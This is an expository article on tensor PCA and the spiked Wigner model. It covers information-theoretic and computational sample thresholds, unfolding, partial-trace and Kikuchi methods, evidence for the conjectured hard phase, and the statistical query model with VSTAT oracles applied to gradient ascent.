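# Tensor PCA and the spiked Wigner model: statistical query lower bounds and the sample cost of gradient methods

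## What are the spiked Wigner model and tensor PCA?

Tensor principal component analysis, or tensor PCA, is a problem in high-dimensional statistics. The task is to find one hidden direction from arrays of random numbers that contain a faint pattern built from it. When the arrays are matrices, the problem is called the spiked Wigner model. Arrays with three or more indices are called tensors. Statisticians and computer scientists use the problem to study how much data an algorithm needs, and how much more it needs when it must also be fast.

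Researchers now use the matrix case to test a common way of predicting how many samples an algorithm needs. Dudeja and Hsu (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA*, proved that statistical query algorithms, which can query approximate averages but cannot access the data, need about d² samples to find a hidden vector with d entries. Gradient ascent, which many researchers count among these algorithms, succeeds with about d samples. For a vector with 1000 entries, the lower bound is about a million samples, while gradient ascent needs about a thousand.

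### The matrix case

Let v₀ be an unknown vector with d entries and norm 1. The matrix v₀v₀ᵀ has d rows and d columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of v₀. Every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank one. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is again 1. In the spiked Wigner model the statistician observes n matrices

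T_i = v₀v₀ᵀ + W_i,  for i = 1, …, n,

where each entry of each noise matrix W_i is an independent standard Gaussian number, with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix v₀v₀ᵀ is the signal, or spike.

When d = 1000, a typical entry of v₀ has size 1/√1000, about 0.032, because the squared entries sum to 1. A typical entry of the signal has size 1/d = 0.001, and a noise entry has size 1. Averaging n matrices shrinks the noise entries to about 1/√n, so they reach the size of the signal entries only at n = d², or a million matrices. Estimating the signal matrix with no assumptions about its structure takes about this many samples.

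But this matrix is highly structured, since a thousand unknown numbers determine all of its million entries. We can check a candidate for v₀ by multiplying each entry of the averaged matrix by the matching entry of v₀v₀ᵀ and adding up the results. If the candidate is correct, the signal contributes exactly 1 to the sum, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves a Gaussian error of size 1/√n. With a hundred matrices, the error would be about 0.1. The difficulty is therefore in finding the right candidate, since checking one takes little computation.

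### Tensors of order k

A tensor of order k is an array with k indices, each running from 1 to d, so it has d^k entries. The tensor v₀^⊗k has, at position (i₁, …, i_k), the product of the corresponding k entries of v₀. Tensor PCA of order k replaces the matrices above with

T_i = v₀^⊗k + W_i,

again with independent standard Gaussian noise in every entry. The signal still has norm 1, now spread over many more entries, each of size about d^(−k/2). With d = 1000 and k = 3 there are a billion entries, and the signal in each is about 0.00003. The number of unknowns has stayed at a thousand.

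This is the symmetric version, which is what "tensor PCA" usually means. In the asymmetric version, the signal is a product v₁ ⊗ v₂ ⊗ … ⊗ v_k of k unit vectors that may all differ. Dudeja and Hsu also treat intermediate cases, such as v₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ v₂, because the degree of symmetry affects how many samples statistical query algorithms need.

Some authors also make the noise symmetric, which matters much less. Averaging a tensor over all k! orderings of its indices leaves a symmetric signal unchanged and divides the noise by √(k!) wherever the indices are distinct. *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* (2026) shows that the two versions are equivalent for estimation after rescaling the signal by √(k!), which does not depend on d.

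When k is even, v₀ and −v₀ produce the same signal, so no method can tell them apart. In this case, finding v₀ means finding it up to sign.

### Testing and estimation

In the testing problem, the statistician has to decide whether the n tensors contain the signal or only noise. In the estimation problem, the signal is known to be present, and the statistician has to find it.

The overlap m = ⟨x, v₀⟩, the inner product of a candidate unit vector x with the hidden one, measures progress in estimation. It is 1 when the two vectors coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, use two standard criteria: weak recovery means that the overlap stays away from 0 as d grows, and strong recovery means that it tends to 1. Dudeja and Hsu instead require an estimate within distance 1/4 of the signal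 tensor. The squared distance between x^⊗k and v₀^⊗k is 2 − 2m^k, so an estimate of the form x^⊗k meets their condition exactly when m^k ≥ 31/32. In the matrix case (k = 2), this requires an overlap of at least 0.984 in absolute value.

One can turn a good estimator into a test by running it on half of the samples and checking its answer against the other half with the sum described above, which is near m^k if there is a signal and near 0 if there is none. A proof that testing is hard therefore often shows that estimation is hard too, as Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*.

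The reverse does not hold in general. In the matrix case, the signal adds 1 to the sum of the averaged matrix's diagonal entries, whatever v₀ is, and the noise in that sum has size √(d/n). With d = 1000 and n = 100,000, the noise is 0.1, so the sum is enough to detect the signal reliably, but it contains no information about the direction of v₀.

### One average in place of n samples

The statistician can throw away the individual tensors and keep only their average T̄. To see why, write down the likelihood of the data for a candidate unit vector x. Up to a constant factor it is the exponential of

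−½ Σ ‖T_i − x^⊗k‖² = −½ Σ ‖T_i‖² + n⟨T̄, x^⊗k⟩ − n/2.

The first term on the right does not involve x and the last is a constant, so the candidate x and the data appear together only in the middle term, through T̄. T̄ is therefore a sufficient statistic. It is a noisy copy of the signal, with noise of variance 1/n in each entry, so n samples with noise variance 1 give exactly as much information about the signal as one sample with noise variance 1/n.

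One can also turn T̄ back into n independent samples with the right distribution, without knowing v₀. To do this, one draws n fresh tensors G₁, …, G_n of standard Gaussian noise, computes their average Ḡ, and forms T̄ + G_i − Ḡ for each i. Each entry has variance 1/n + (1 − 1/n) = 1, and the correlations between different samples cancel. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of step Gaussian cloning.

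Statistical queries still require the version with n separate tensors, because each query concerns a function of one random sample. The signal in each sample must also be weak. Brennan and colleagues observe that if a single tensor contained a very strong signal, an algorithm could use one query to check whether any vector fits that tensor well, and an exhaustive search would count as a single step. A signal of norm 1 rules this out for large d, since the best-fitting vector in pure noise already reaches a value of order √d.

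Because of this equivalence, papers can state the same problem in different forms. Some fix the noise and count samples, while others take a single tensor and vary the strength of its signal, usually written λ. Dudeja and Hsu (2022), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, vary both the number of samples and the signal strength. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) keeps the signal at norm 1 and shrinks the noise. Montanari and Richard (2014), who introduced the problem in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, write β for the signal strength and multiply symmetrised noise by √(k/d). The table converts each form to the sample size n and gives the values that correspond to two sample sizes prominent in the literature, d^(k/2) and d^(k−1).

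| Source | Data | Sample size n | At n = d^(k/2) | At n = d^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dudeja and Hsu, on statistical queries | n tensors v₀^⊗k + W | n | n = d^(k/2) | n = d^(k−1) |
| *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* | one tensor v₀^⊗k + W/√n | n | n = d^(k/2) | n = d^(k−1) |
| Dudeja and Hsu, on communication complexity | N tensors λv₀^⊗k + W | Nλ² | Nλ² = d^(k/2) | Nλ² = d^(k−1) |
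| Das and Schramm | one tensor λ√N v₀^⊗k + W, with N = d | Nλ² = dλ² | λ = N^((k−2)/4) | λ = N^((k−2)/2) |
| Montanari and Richard | one tensor βv₀^⊗k + Z | β²d/k | β = √k · d^((k−2)/4) | β = √k · d^((k−2)/2) |

The notation is easy to confuse because N is the number of samples in one paper and the dimension in another, although the expression Nλ² appears in both. Gaps also look smaller in terms of λ than in terms of n, because n grows with the square of the signal strength. For d = 1000 and k = 3, the two right-hand columns of the table are about 31,600 and 1,000,000 samples, which differ by a factor of 32. The corresponding values of λ are 5.6 and 32, which differ by a factor of less than 6.

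### The overlap at a random start, and the likelihood objective

A random unit vector x is the natural starting point for an algorithm that has no information about v₀. If we rotate the coordinates so that v₀ points along the first axis, the overlap of x with v₀ is the first entry of x. The squares of the d entries of x sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each has mean 1/d. The overlap is therefore small, typically of size 1/√d.

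For d = 1000 this is 0.032. Roughly one draw in six hundred has an overlap above 0.1 in absolute value, and an overlap of one half practically never occurs. Almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a thin band around the set where m = 0. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) call this set the equator in *Algorithmic Thresholds for Tensor PCA*.

What the algorithm tries to increase from there is usually the likelihood. In the formula above only the term with T̄ depends on x, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the unit vector that maximises

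F(x) = ⟨T̄, x^⊗k⟩ = Σ T̄(i₁, …, i_k) x(i₁) ⋯ x(i_k),

the averaged tensor with x inserted in all k slots. Substituting the model gives

F(x) = m^k + g(x)/√n,

where g(x) is a standard Gaussian number at each fixed x. The values of g at two points x and y have covariance ⟨x, y⟩^k, so the noise forms a smooth random landscape over the sphere, on top of which the signal places a peak of height 1 at v₀.

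In the running example with k = 2 and n = 10,000, the noise at any fixed point is about 0.01. The signal term is 1 at v₀, much larger than the noise. At a random start it is m² ≈ 0.001, a tenth of the noise, and with k = 3 it would be about 0.00003, so the value of the objective there is almost all noise. The success of gradient methods depends instead on whether the slope there still contains usable information about v₀.

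For k = 2, F(x) is a quadratic form, and its maximiser is the leading eigenvector of the symmetric part of T̄, which standard routines compute quickly. For k ≥ 3, maximising F for a general tensor is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, and Das and Schramm note that it has little bearing on random tensors with a planted signal.

### Where the models came from, and why they serve as benchmarks

The matrix model grew out of work on ordinary principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, considered data with about as many variables as observations, as in climate records or finance. The measured variances in such data can be far from the true ones. Johnstone drew a 10 × 10 matrix of data in which every direction had the same true variance, and the ten eigenvalues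 computed from it ranged from 0.003 to 3.07.

Johnstone proposed a "spiked" model, in which a few directions have extra variance and all others have variance 1, to study when a large eigenvalue reflects something real. The spiked Wigner model applies the same idea to a matrix whose entries have independent noise, which is easier to analyze than a sample covariance matrix, whose entries depend on one another. Bresler and Harbuzova (2025), in *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation*, proved that for sparse hidden vectors the two models are equally hard computationally over a large part of their parameter range, so studying the simpler model seems to lose little there.

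For k ≥ 3, Montanari and Richard had a different application in mind, fitting statistical models with latent variables. These are quantities that nobody observes, such as the topic of a document. One way to fit such a model is to compute a higher moment of the data, such as how often each triple of words occurs together, and arrange the results in a tensor. The true moment tensor has low rank and contains the parameters of interest, but the measured tensor also includes sampling error. Tensor PCA keeps a single rank-one term and replaces the sampling error with independent Gaussian noise.

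Real sampling error is not like that, but there is some evidence that the difficulty does not depend on this simplification. In their later paper, Dudeja and Hsu also studied vectors whose moments match those of a Gaussian up to order k − 1 and differ at order k along one hidden direction. When the signal is weak enough, their lower bound on the product of samples, memory and passes over the data is the same as for tensor PCA.

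The problem is convenient as a benchmark. Once d and k are fixed, its difficulty depends only on n. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the choice of hidden v₀ doesn't matter, and many quantities, such as the covariance of g above, have exact formulas. Physicists had also studied the landscape g before 2014 as the spherical p-spin model, a model of disordered magnets, and had predicted that it has exponentially many local maxima.

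Researchers study tensor PCA mainly for its statistical-computational gap. For k ≥ 3, about d samples suffice in principle, but the best known polynomial-time algorithms need about d^(k/2). *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes such gaps in many similar problems. Nobody can yet prove that the gaps are unavoidable, so researchers instead prove that restricted classes of algorithms fail inside them. They have analyzed most of the established classes, including statistical query algorithms, on tensor PCA. The spiked Wigner model, which is the case k = 2, has no gap in order of magnitude, since about d samples are necessary and a fast algorithm succeeds with about d. This makes it a useful test case, because a lower bound of d² for some class of algorithms must reflect a restriction on that class.

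## How many samples are needed, with and without a limit on computing time?

If computing time is unlimited, an exhaustive search can succeed with about d samples at every order k. The best known polynomial-time methods need about d^(k/2) samples.

### Unlimited computing time

Suppose we cover the unit sphere in d dimensions with a finite grid, fine enough that one of its points lies close to v₀. Such a grid has about e^(cd) points, where c depends on the accuracy. The search evaluates the likelihood objective F(x) = m^k + g(x)/√n at every point and keeps the one with the highest value. Near v₀ the value is about 1. Far from v₀ it is mostly noise of size 1/√n, and the largest of e^(cd) Gaussian numbers of that size is about √(2cd/n). Once n is a large enough multiple of d, the noise can't produce a value close to 1 far from v₀.

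The exact maximiser x̂ satisfies F(x̂) ≥ F(v₀), which gives m^k ≥ 1 − C√(d/n) for a constant C that depends only on k. The overlap m therefore tends to 1 when n grows faster than d.

A similar count shows that n must be at least of order d. Each sample is a tensor with a signal of norm 1 and noise of variance 1 in each entry, so it provides at most half a nat of information about v₀ (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Identifying v₀ among e^(cd) candidates takes cd nats.

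For k ≥ 3 the boundary is sharp. *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA* (Wein, El Alaoui and Moore, 2019) collects the results for vectors v₀ drawn from many common distributions, such as independent random signs. In terms of samples, the threshold is n = λ_c² d/k!, where λ_c is a constant that depends on k and the distribution. Some estimator has an overlap with v₀ that stays away from zero above this threshold, while below it no estimator does and no test for the signal does better than guessing. *Statistical thresholds for Tensor PCA* (2018) shows that maximum likelihood estimation succeeds down to the same threshold as testing, and that its overlap with v₀ jumps at that threshold.

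### The matrix case

For k = 2, the maximum likelihood estimate is the leading eigenvector of (T̄ + T̄ᵀ)/2. This matrix equals v₀v₀ᵀ + Z, where Z is a symmetric noise matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/(2n). By Wigner's semicircle law, when d is large the eigenvalues of Z fill the interval from −2σ to 2σ, where σ² = d/(2n).

Adding v₀v₀ᵀ can push one eigenvalue out of this interval. A number z outside it is an eigenvalue of v₀v₀ᵀ + Z exactly when

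v₀ᵀ(z − Z)⁻¹v₀ = 1.

The noise has no preferred direction, so for large d the left side is close to G(z), the average of 1/(z − μ) over the eigenvalues μ of Z. For the semicircle law, G satisfies σ²G² − zG + 1 = 0 and falls from 1/σ at z = 2σ towards 0 as z grows. The equation G(z) = 1 therefore has a solution only if 1/σ > 1, that is, if n > d/2. Setting G = 1 in the quadratic gives the separate eigenvalue, z = 1 + σ².

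The eigenvector at z is proportional to (z − Z)⁻¹v₀, and its squared overlap with v₀ works out to −1/G′(z). Differentiating the quadratic at G = 1 gives G′(z) = −1/(1 − σ²), so

m² = 1 − σ² = 1 − d/(2n)  for n > d/2,

and m² tends to 0 for n ≤ d/2. Szwagier, Mai and Goulart (2026), in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Symmetric Tensor Unfolding*, prove a formula for all even orders that reduces to this one at k = 2. They write it as 1 − τ⁻², where τ is the signal strength relative to the noise, here √(2n/d).

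For d = 1000, the transition comes at 500 matrices. The squared overlap is 0.5 with 1000 matrices and 0.95 with 10,000. Dudeja and Hsu require an accuracy of m² ≥ 31/32 in their lower bound. Reaching it takes n = 16d, or 16,000 matrices, which is still proportional to d. The transition comes at a smaller n than a comparison of sizes would suggest, since at n = d/2 the largest eigenvalue of the noise is 2, twice that of the signal.

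Repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix finds the leading eigenvector. Each multiplication takes about d² operations, and the number of multiplications grows only like log d once n exceeds d/2 by a constant factor. Wein and colleagues report that for many distributions of v₀, including random signs, no method reaches a non-vanishing overlap when n is below d/2, however long it runs. The matrix case therefore has no hard phase for these distributions. A hard phase can appear when the statistician knows in advance that v₀ has special structure, such as mostly zero entries. An exhaustive search can then succeed with fewer than d/2 matrices in cases where researchers expect every fast method to fail.

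### Unfolding a tensor into a matrix

Tensors of order 3 and above have no notion of a leading eigenvector as convenient as the one for matrices. Montanari and Richard proposed first rearranging the tensor into a matrix, which is called unfolding.

For k = 4, the averaged tensor has entries T̄(i₁, i₂, i₃, i₄). We can arrange them in a d² × d² matrix, with rows indexed by (i₁, i₂) and columns by (i₃, i₄). The signal in each entry is the product of v₀(i₁)v₀(i₂) and v₀(i₃)v₀(i₄), so the signal matrix is uuᵀ, where u is the unit vector whose d² entries are the products v₀(i)v₀(j). The noise entries are still independent with variance 1/n.

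For every even k, the same regrouping produces a spiked Wigner model of dimension D = d^(k/2). After the matrix is averaged with its transpose, the largest noise eigenvalue is √(2D/n) and the signal eigenvalue is 1. By the calculation above, the leading eigenvector û starts to correlate with u at n = D/2 = d^(k/2)/2. Arranging the entries of û in a matrix with d rows and taking its leading left singular vector gives an estimate of v₀. For k = 4, this matrix is a noisy copy of v₀v₀ᵀ.

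One can reduce the noise further by averaging the tensor over all k! orderings of its indices before unfolding. The unfolded matrix then contains repeated rows, which breaks the independence on which the standard theory depends. Szwagier and colleagues remove the repetitions and show that what remains behaves like an ordinary Wigner matrix. Converted to samples, their transition lies at

n = ((k/2)!/k!) · d^(k/2).

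This gives d/2 for k = 2 and d²/12 for k = 4. With d = 1000 and k = 4, full averaging lowers the requirement from 500,000 tensors to about 83,000. For even k, the result settles a conjecture Montanari and Richard made in 2014 for symmetric noise. Full averaging changes only the constant, and the power of d stays at k/2.

For odd k the indices don't divide evenly. With k = 3, unfolding produces a matrix M with d rows and d² columns. Its noise has spectral norm about d/√n, which is smaller than the signal only when n exceeds d². Unfolding needs fewer samples than that because the leading left singular vector of M is the leading eigenvector of MMᵀ, and most of the noise in MMᵀ barely affects its eigenvectors. The diagonal noise entries are all close to d²/n, so they add roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, which changes no eigenvector. The remaining noise entries have size about d/n and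 form a d × d matrix of spectral norm about 2d^(3/2)/n. The signal in MMᵀ still has size 1, so unfolding works once n is a large enough multiple of d^(3/2). Montanari and Richard proved the d² bound and conjectured the d^(3/2) bound, which Hopkins, Shi and Steurer later confirmed for k = 3.

### The partial trace

Unfolding is expensive in memory, since at d = 1000 and k = 4 the matrix has a million rows. The partial trace gets by with a much smaller object. For k = 4 it sums over one pair of equal indices:

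P(i, j) = Σ_l T̄(i, j, l, l).

The signal contributes v₀(i)v₀(j) Σ_l v₀(l)², which equals v₀(i)v₀(j) because the squared entries of v₀ sum to 1. So P is v₀v₀ᵀ plus noise. Each noise entry is a sum of d independent numbers of variance 1/n, so it has variance d/n.

For general even k, the partial trace sums over (k − 2)/2 pairs of indices. The noise variance becomes d^((k−2)/2)/n, the same as in the spiked Wigner model with n/d^((k−2)/2) samples. That model requires more than d/2 samples, so the partial trace requires n > d^(k/2)/2. The leading eigenvector of the partial trace estimates v₀ directly, with squared overlap 1 − d^(k/2)/(2n).

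With d = 1000, k = 4 and a million tensors, the squared overlap is 0.5, so the overlap is 0.71. One further step raises it to 0.996. This step averages a million fresh tensors and inserts the current vector x, which has overlap m, into all slots but one of the average. The result is m^(k−1)v₀ plus a noise vector of length about √(d/n). Here the signal has length 0.35 and the noise 0.03.

Wein and colleagues show that one such step is enough for any k ≥ 3, even without fresh samples, once the overlap is a positive constant and n is much larger than d. If d^(k/2) is the limit for fast methods, the best overlap they can reach is close to either 0 or 1, whereas in the matrix case it rises gradually with n.

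When k is odd, summing over (k − 1)/2 pairs of indices leaves a vector instead of a matrix. For k = 3, this vector is v₀ plus noise of length d/√n. With n = d^(3/2) tensors, its overlap with v₀ is about d^(−1/4). For d = 1000, that means about 31,600 tensors and an overlap of about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for a random vector. The odd case therefore needs a second stage that starts from this vector and increases its overlap with v₀.

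### Trading running time for samples

A range of methods lies between exhaustive search and a simple eigenvector computation. Wein and colleagues built one family of them, the Kikuchi hierarchy, named after an approximation from statistical physics. Its level ℓ sets how much computation the method uses.

For even k, the level-ℓ method builds a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to sets of ℓ indices from 1 to d. If exactly k indices belong to only one of the sets I and J, the matrix entry in row I and column J is the tensor entry at those k indices; otherwise it is 0. With k = 4 and ℓ = 3, for instance, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} give the entry T̄(2, 3, 4, 5).

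The construction is easiest to follow when every entry of v₀ is ±1/√d. Each set I then has a value, the product of the signs of v₀ over its members. Multiplying the values for I and J cancels the signs of the shared indices and leaves the sign of the signal's entry at the remaining k indices. The vector of these values, one per set, is therefore an eigenvector of the signal part of the matrix.

Each row has R non-zero entries, where R grows like (ℓd)^(k/2). The signal entries have size d^(−k/2), so the signal eigenvalue is R·d^(−k/2). The noise has spectral norm of order √(Rℓ/n). If the noise entries were independent the norm would be only √(R/n), but the same tensor entry appears at many places in the matrix. The signal exceeds the noise when n is larger than a constant times

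d^(k/2) / ℓ^((k−2)/2),

and the running time is d^(O(ℓ)). At a constant level such as ℓ = k/2 the method is close to unfolding. For k = 4 the requirement is about d²/ℓ samples, so ℓ = √d lowers it to d^(3/2) at the price of a running time of d^(O(√d)). As ℓ approaches d, the sample size falls to about d and the running time becomes exponential. For matrices the formula does not depend on ℓ, so extra time gains nothing.

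The original analysis required log d times as many samples. A constant level saves only a constant factor, and log d eventually exceeds any constant, so it was unclear whether a slower polynomial-time method could succeed with fewer samples than a faster one. *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection of open problems, notes that removing the logarithm would mean that tensor PCA has no sharp threshold for polynomial-time algorithms. Kothari and Xu (2025), in *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices*, removed the logarithm for both even and odd k, for all levels up to a small power of d.

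So any fixed fraction of d^(k/2) samples, say a hundredth, is enough for some polynomial-time algorithm, though the exponent of its running time grows as the fraction shrinks. Schmidhuber and Hastings (2026) proved the corresponding result for planted k-XOR, a related problem where the data are noisy products of k unknown signs, in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR*.

### The conjectured hard phase

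The conjecture is that, for every k ≥ 3 and every fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect or estimate the signal from d^(k/2−ε) samples. It concerns the exponent because constant factors can vary. Sample sizes between d and d^(k/2) form the conjectured hard phase, which runs from about a thousand to about a million samples when d = 1000 and k = 4.

Das and Schramm described the conjecture as open in October 2026, as did Szwagier and colleagues in November. Nobody has found an algorithm that violates it. A proof is out of reach for now because it would imply P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could maximise the likelihood in polynomial time. The evidence for the conjecture comes from lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms, including statistical query algorithms, and from reductions between problems.

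One of these classes is the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large convex optimisation problems that give upper bounds on a polynomial such as F. If a level of the hierarchy can be used to prove that pure noise never produces a peak of height 1, it can be used to detect a signal, which does produce one. Level D takes time d^(O(D)). According to Das and Schramm, Hopkins, Shi and Steurer proved that level 4 fails below about d^(3/2) samples for k = 3, and later work extended this result to every k and to levels as high as a small power of d. Rajendran (2022) proves bounds of this kind in *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy*. They rule out even subexponential running times within the hierarchy.

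These bounds concern certification, which is more demanding than detection because the algorithm has to prove that no peak exists. Even for certification, the bounds can suggest that a problem is harder than it is. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) points to a recent certification algorithm for learning parity with noise, a problem about linear equations modulo 2, that succeeds where known sum-of-squares bounds suggest hardness. That algorithm exploits algebraic structure, and nobody has found comparable structure in tensor PCA.

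Low-degree polynomials give more direct evidence about detection and estimation. The method considers all polynomials of degree D in the entries of the data and checks whether any has an average value that differs between signal and noise by more than its typical fluctuation. Polynomials of degree about log d already include many spectral methods. Wein illustrates this with the sum of the 2j-th powers of a matrix's eigenvalues, which is a polynomial in the matrix's entries. If noise eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 and the signal produces one at 1 + ε, the sum is at most d without the signal and at least (1 + ε)^(2j) with it. A value of j proportional to log d separates the two cases.

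Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira proved that degree-D polynomials fail to detect the signal when n is far below d^(k/2)/D^((k−2)/2). This is the Kikuchi trade-off with D in place of ℓ, so the algorithms match the lower bound along the whole curve, up to factors in the exponent of the running time. *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* extends the bound to estimating vectors with independent entries from a broad class of distributions. Below a constant multiple of the same curve, polynomials of degree up to a small power of d estimate the vector no better asymptotically than a guess that ignores the data.

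It has become less certain what such a bound implies about all algorithms. In 2018 Hopkins conjectured that, for sufficiently symmetric and noisy problems, the failure of low-degree polynomials implies the failure of all comparably fast algorithms. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a general form of this conjecture with an algorithm that runs in slightly more than polynomial time. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time form.

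Mao's counterexample is a random graph. Each vertex has a hidden vector of zeros and ones, and a random bilinear formula modulo 2, applied to the vectors of two vertices, determines whether those vertices share an edge. Any small collection of edges looks exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot detect the hidden structure. But the graph as a whole satisfies algebraic relations that make a matrix built from the edges rank-deficient, which Gaussian elimination can detect. The relations survive even if one replaces a small fixed fraction of the edges with random ones. The construction extends to tensors of any fixed order and to Gaussian noise.

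*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another noisy problem that low-degree bounds wrongly classify as hard, although this one lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required. All of these examples rely on codes or similar structure built in on purpose. The signal in tensor PCA is a plain product of real numbers, and none of the counterexamples yields an algorithm for it. The low-degree bound for tensor PCA is still a strong reason to doubt that faster algorithms exist, because the method has correctly predicted the limits of known algorithms in dozens of similar problems. However, no general conjecture now supports the method, and nobody has yet found the right condition for a repaired one.

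Reductions provide a different kind of evidence because they cover all polynomial-time algorithms at once. Brennan and Bresler showed that a polynomial-time algorithm using fewer than d^(k/2) samples would also solve a version of the planted clique problem for hypergraphs. In the ordinary planted clique problem, the task is to find a fully connected group of vertices hidden in a random graph. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that, after decades of effort, no polynomial-time algorithm finds groups much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. The hardness of the hypergraph version, in which each edge joins more than two vertices, is a less studied assumption, and the evidence from the reduction is only as strong as that assumption.

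Bresler and Harbuzova (2026), in *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA*, start instead from planted k-XOR, whose hardness cryptographers also rely on. They multiply pairs of noisy observations that share some indices. The signs at the shared indices cancel, as in the Kikuchi matrix, leaving a noisier observation of the product of the remaining signs. They then combine many of these products so that the noise has the right distribution. This turns k-XOR near its conjectured threshold into tensor PCA near d^(k/2), provided the order of the k-XOR problem is large enough.

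The same technique connects tensor PCA problems of different orders. If a polynomial-time algorithm solved order 4 with about d^(2−2η) samples, for some fixed η > 0, then another polynomial-time algorithm would solve order 7 with about d^(7/2−η) samples.

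## What is a statistical query algorithm, and is gradient descent one?

A statistical query algorithm learns about a distribution only through an oracle, without seeing any samples. It picks a function of one sample, asks for the average of that function over the distribution, and receives a number close to the true average. Lower bounds for these algorithms concern how many queries they need and how accurate the answers have to be. Because the bounds restrict access to the data and leave computing time unlimited, they don't depend on assuming that some other problem is hard.

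### Kearns's model

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s for learning from labelled examples. A query consists of a tolerance τ and a function h with values between −1 and 1. The oracle may return any number within τ of the true mean of h.

The original purpose of statistical queries was to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, as Reyzin (2020) explains in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. Suppose the labels are ±1 and a random tenth of them are flipped. Every correlation between the label and a function of the example is then multiplied by 0.8, so a true correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.4. If the error rate is known, dividing by 0.8 recovers the original value. An algorithm that needs only approximate averages therefore also works on mislabelled data, but it needs a larger sample.

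The tolerance τ also serves as a proxy for the sample size. Answering B queries, fixed in advance, to within τ from real data takes on the order of log(B)/τ² samples, so halving the tolerance requires four times as much data.

### The VSTAT oracle and its effective sample size

A fixed tolerance of 1/√n overstates the error of an average over n samples when the query concerns a rare event. For example, if a function equals 1 on one sample in a thousand and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.001. With n = 10,000, an average over real samples is typically off by about 0.0003, but 1/√n is 0.01, ten times the mean.

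Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, therefore defined a more accurate oracle, VSTAT(n), which Dudeja and Hsu also use. For a query q with values between 0 and 1 and true mean p, VSTAT(n) returns a number p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ max(1/n, √(p(1−p)/n)).

The square root is the standard deviation of an average of n independent zero-one variables with mean p. The term 1/n is larger than the square root when p is within about 1/n of 0 or 1. With n = 10,000, the permitted error is 0.005 at p = 0.5, about 0.0003 at p = 0.001, and 0.0001 at p = 0.

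The number n is called the effective sample size. The oracle holds no samples, but its answers are about as accurate as averages over n samples, so we can compare a lower bound on n with the sample sizes that ordinary algorithms need.

VSTAT(n) is not exactly equivalent to n real samples, because its error never exceeds one standard error, while a real average misses by more than that about a third of the time. Wang, Gu and Liu (2015), in *Sharp Computational-Statistical Phase Transitions via Oracle Computational Model*, point out that answering many queries within this bound can take more than n real samples. Their oracle allows a larger error, which depends on the logarithm of the number of functions the algorithm might query. The difference does not weaken lower bounds proved for VSTAT(n), since smaller errors only help the algorithm.

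### Success against every permitted oracle

The bound limits only the size of each error. The errors may be random, or an adversary who knows v₀ may have chosen them to make the algorithm fail. Dudeja and Hsu count an algorithm as successful only if it succeeds with every oracle that satisfies the bound.

Suppose a query has mean 0.500 under pure noise and 0.503 when a signal is present. With n = 10,000 the permitted error is 0.005, so the oracle may answer 0.500 in both cases, and the algorithm learns nothing from the answer. A single average over real samples would not reliably distinguish the two cases either. But if the algorithm combined many such averages with independent random errors, the errors would tend to cancel, whereas an adversarial oracle can shift every answer in the same direction.

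This requirement makes lower bounds provable, because one can show that an algorithm fails by describing a single permitted oracle with which it fails. The requirement also has some practical appeal, because an algorithm that meets it does not depend on the noise having exactly the assumed distribution.

Some oracles answer from random samples, with no adversary. Reyzin describes an "honest" one, due to Ke Yang, that draws fresh samples for each query and returns the query's average over them. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues studied an oracle that returns the value of a yes-or-no function on one fresh sample. They showed that VSTAT with an effective sample size of order n can simulate n of its answers, so their lower bounds also apply to this oracle. However, both oracles draw new samples for every query, so each of the d coordinates of a gradient would need its own samples, whereas gradient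 ascent computes all of them from the same samples.

### A gradient step as d queries

In the matrix case, the gradient of the likelihood objective at x is (T̄ + T̄ᵀ)x. Its j-th coordinate is the average over the n observed matrices of

q_j(T) = Σ_i (T(i, j) + T(j, i)) x(i).

Once x is fixed, q_j is a function of a single sample, so it is a statistical query. Its true mean is 2m·v₀(j), where m is the overlap, and its standard deviation is about √2. In each step of gradient ascent, the algorithm queries q₁, …, q_d, moves x in the direction of the vector of answers, and rescales it to norm 1. The next step uses d new queries at the new point. For higher-order tensors, the queries have the same form, with x inserted in all slots but one.

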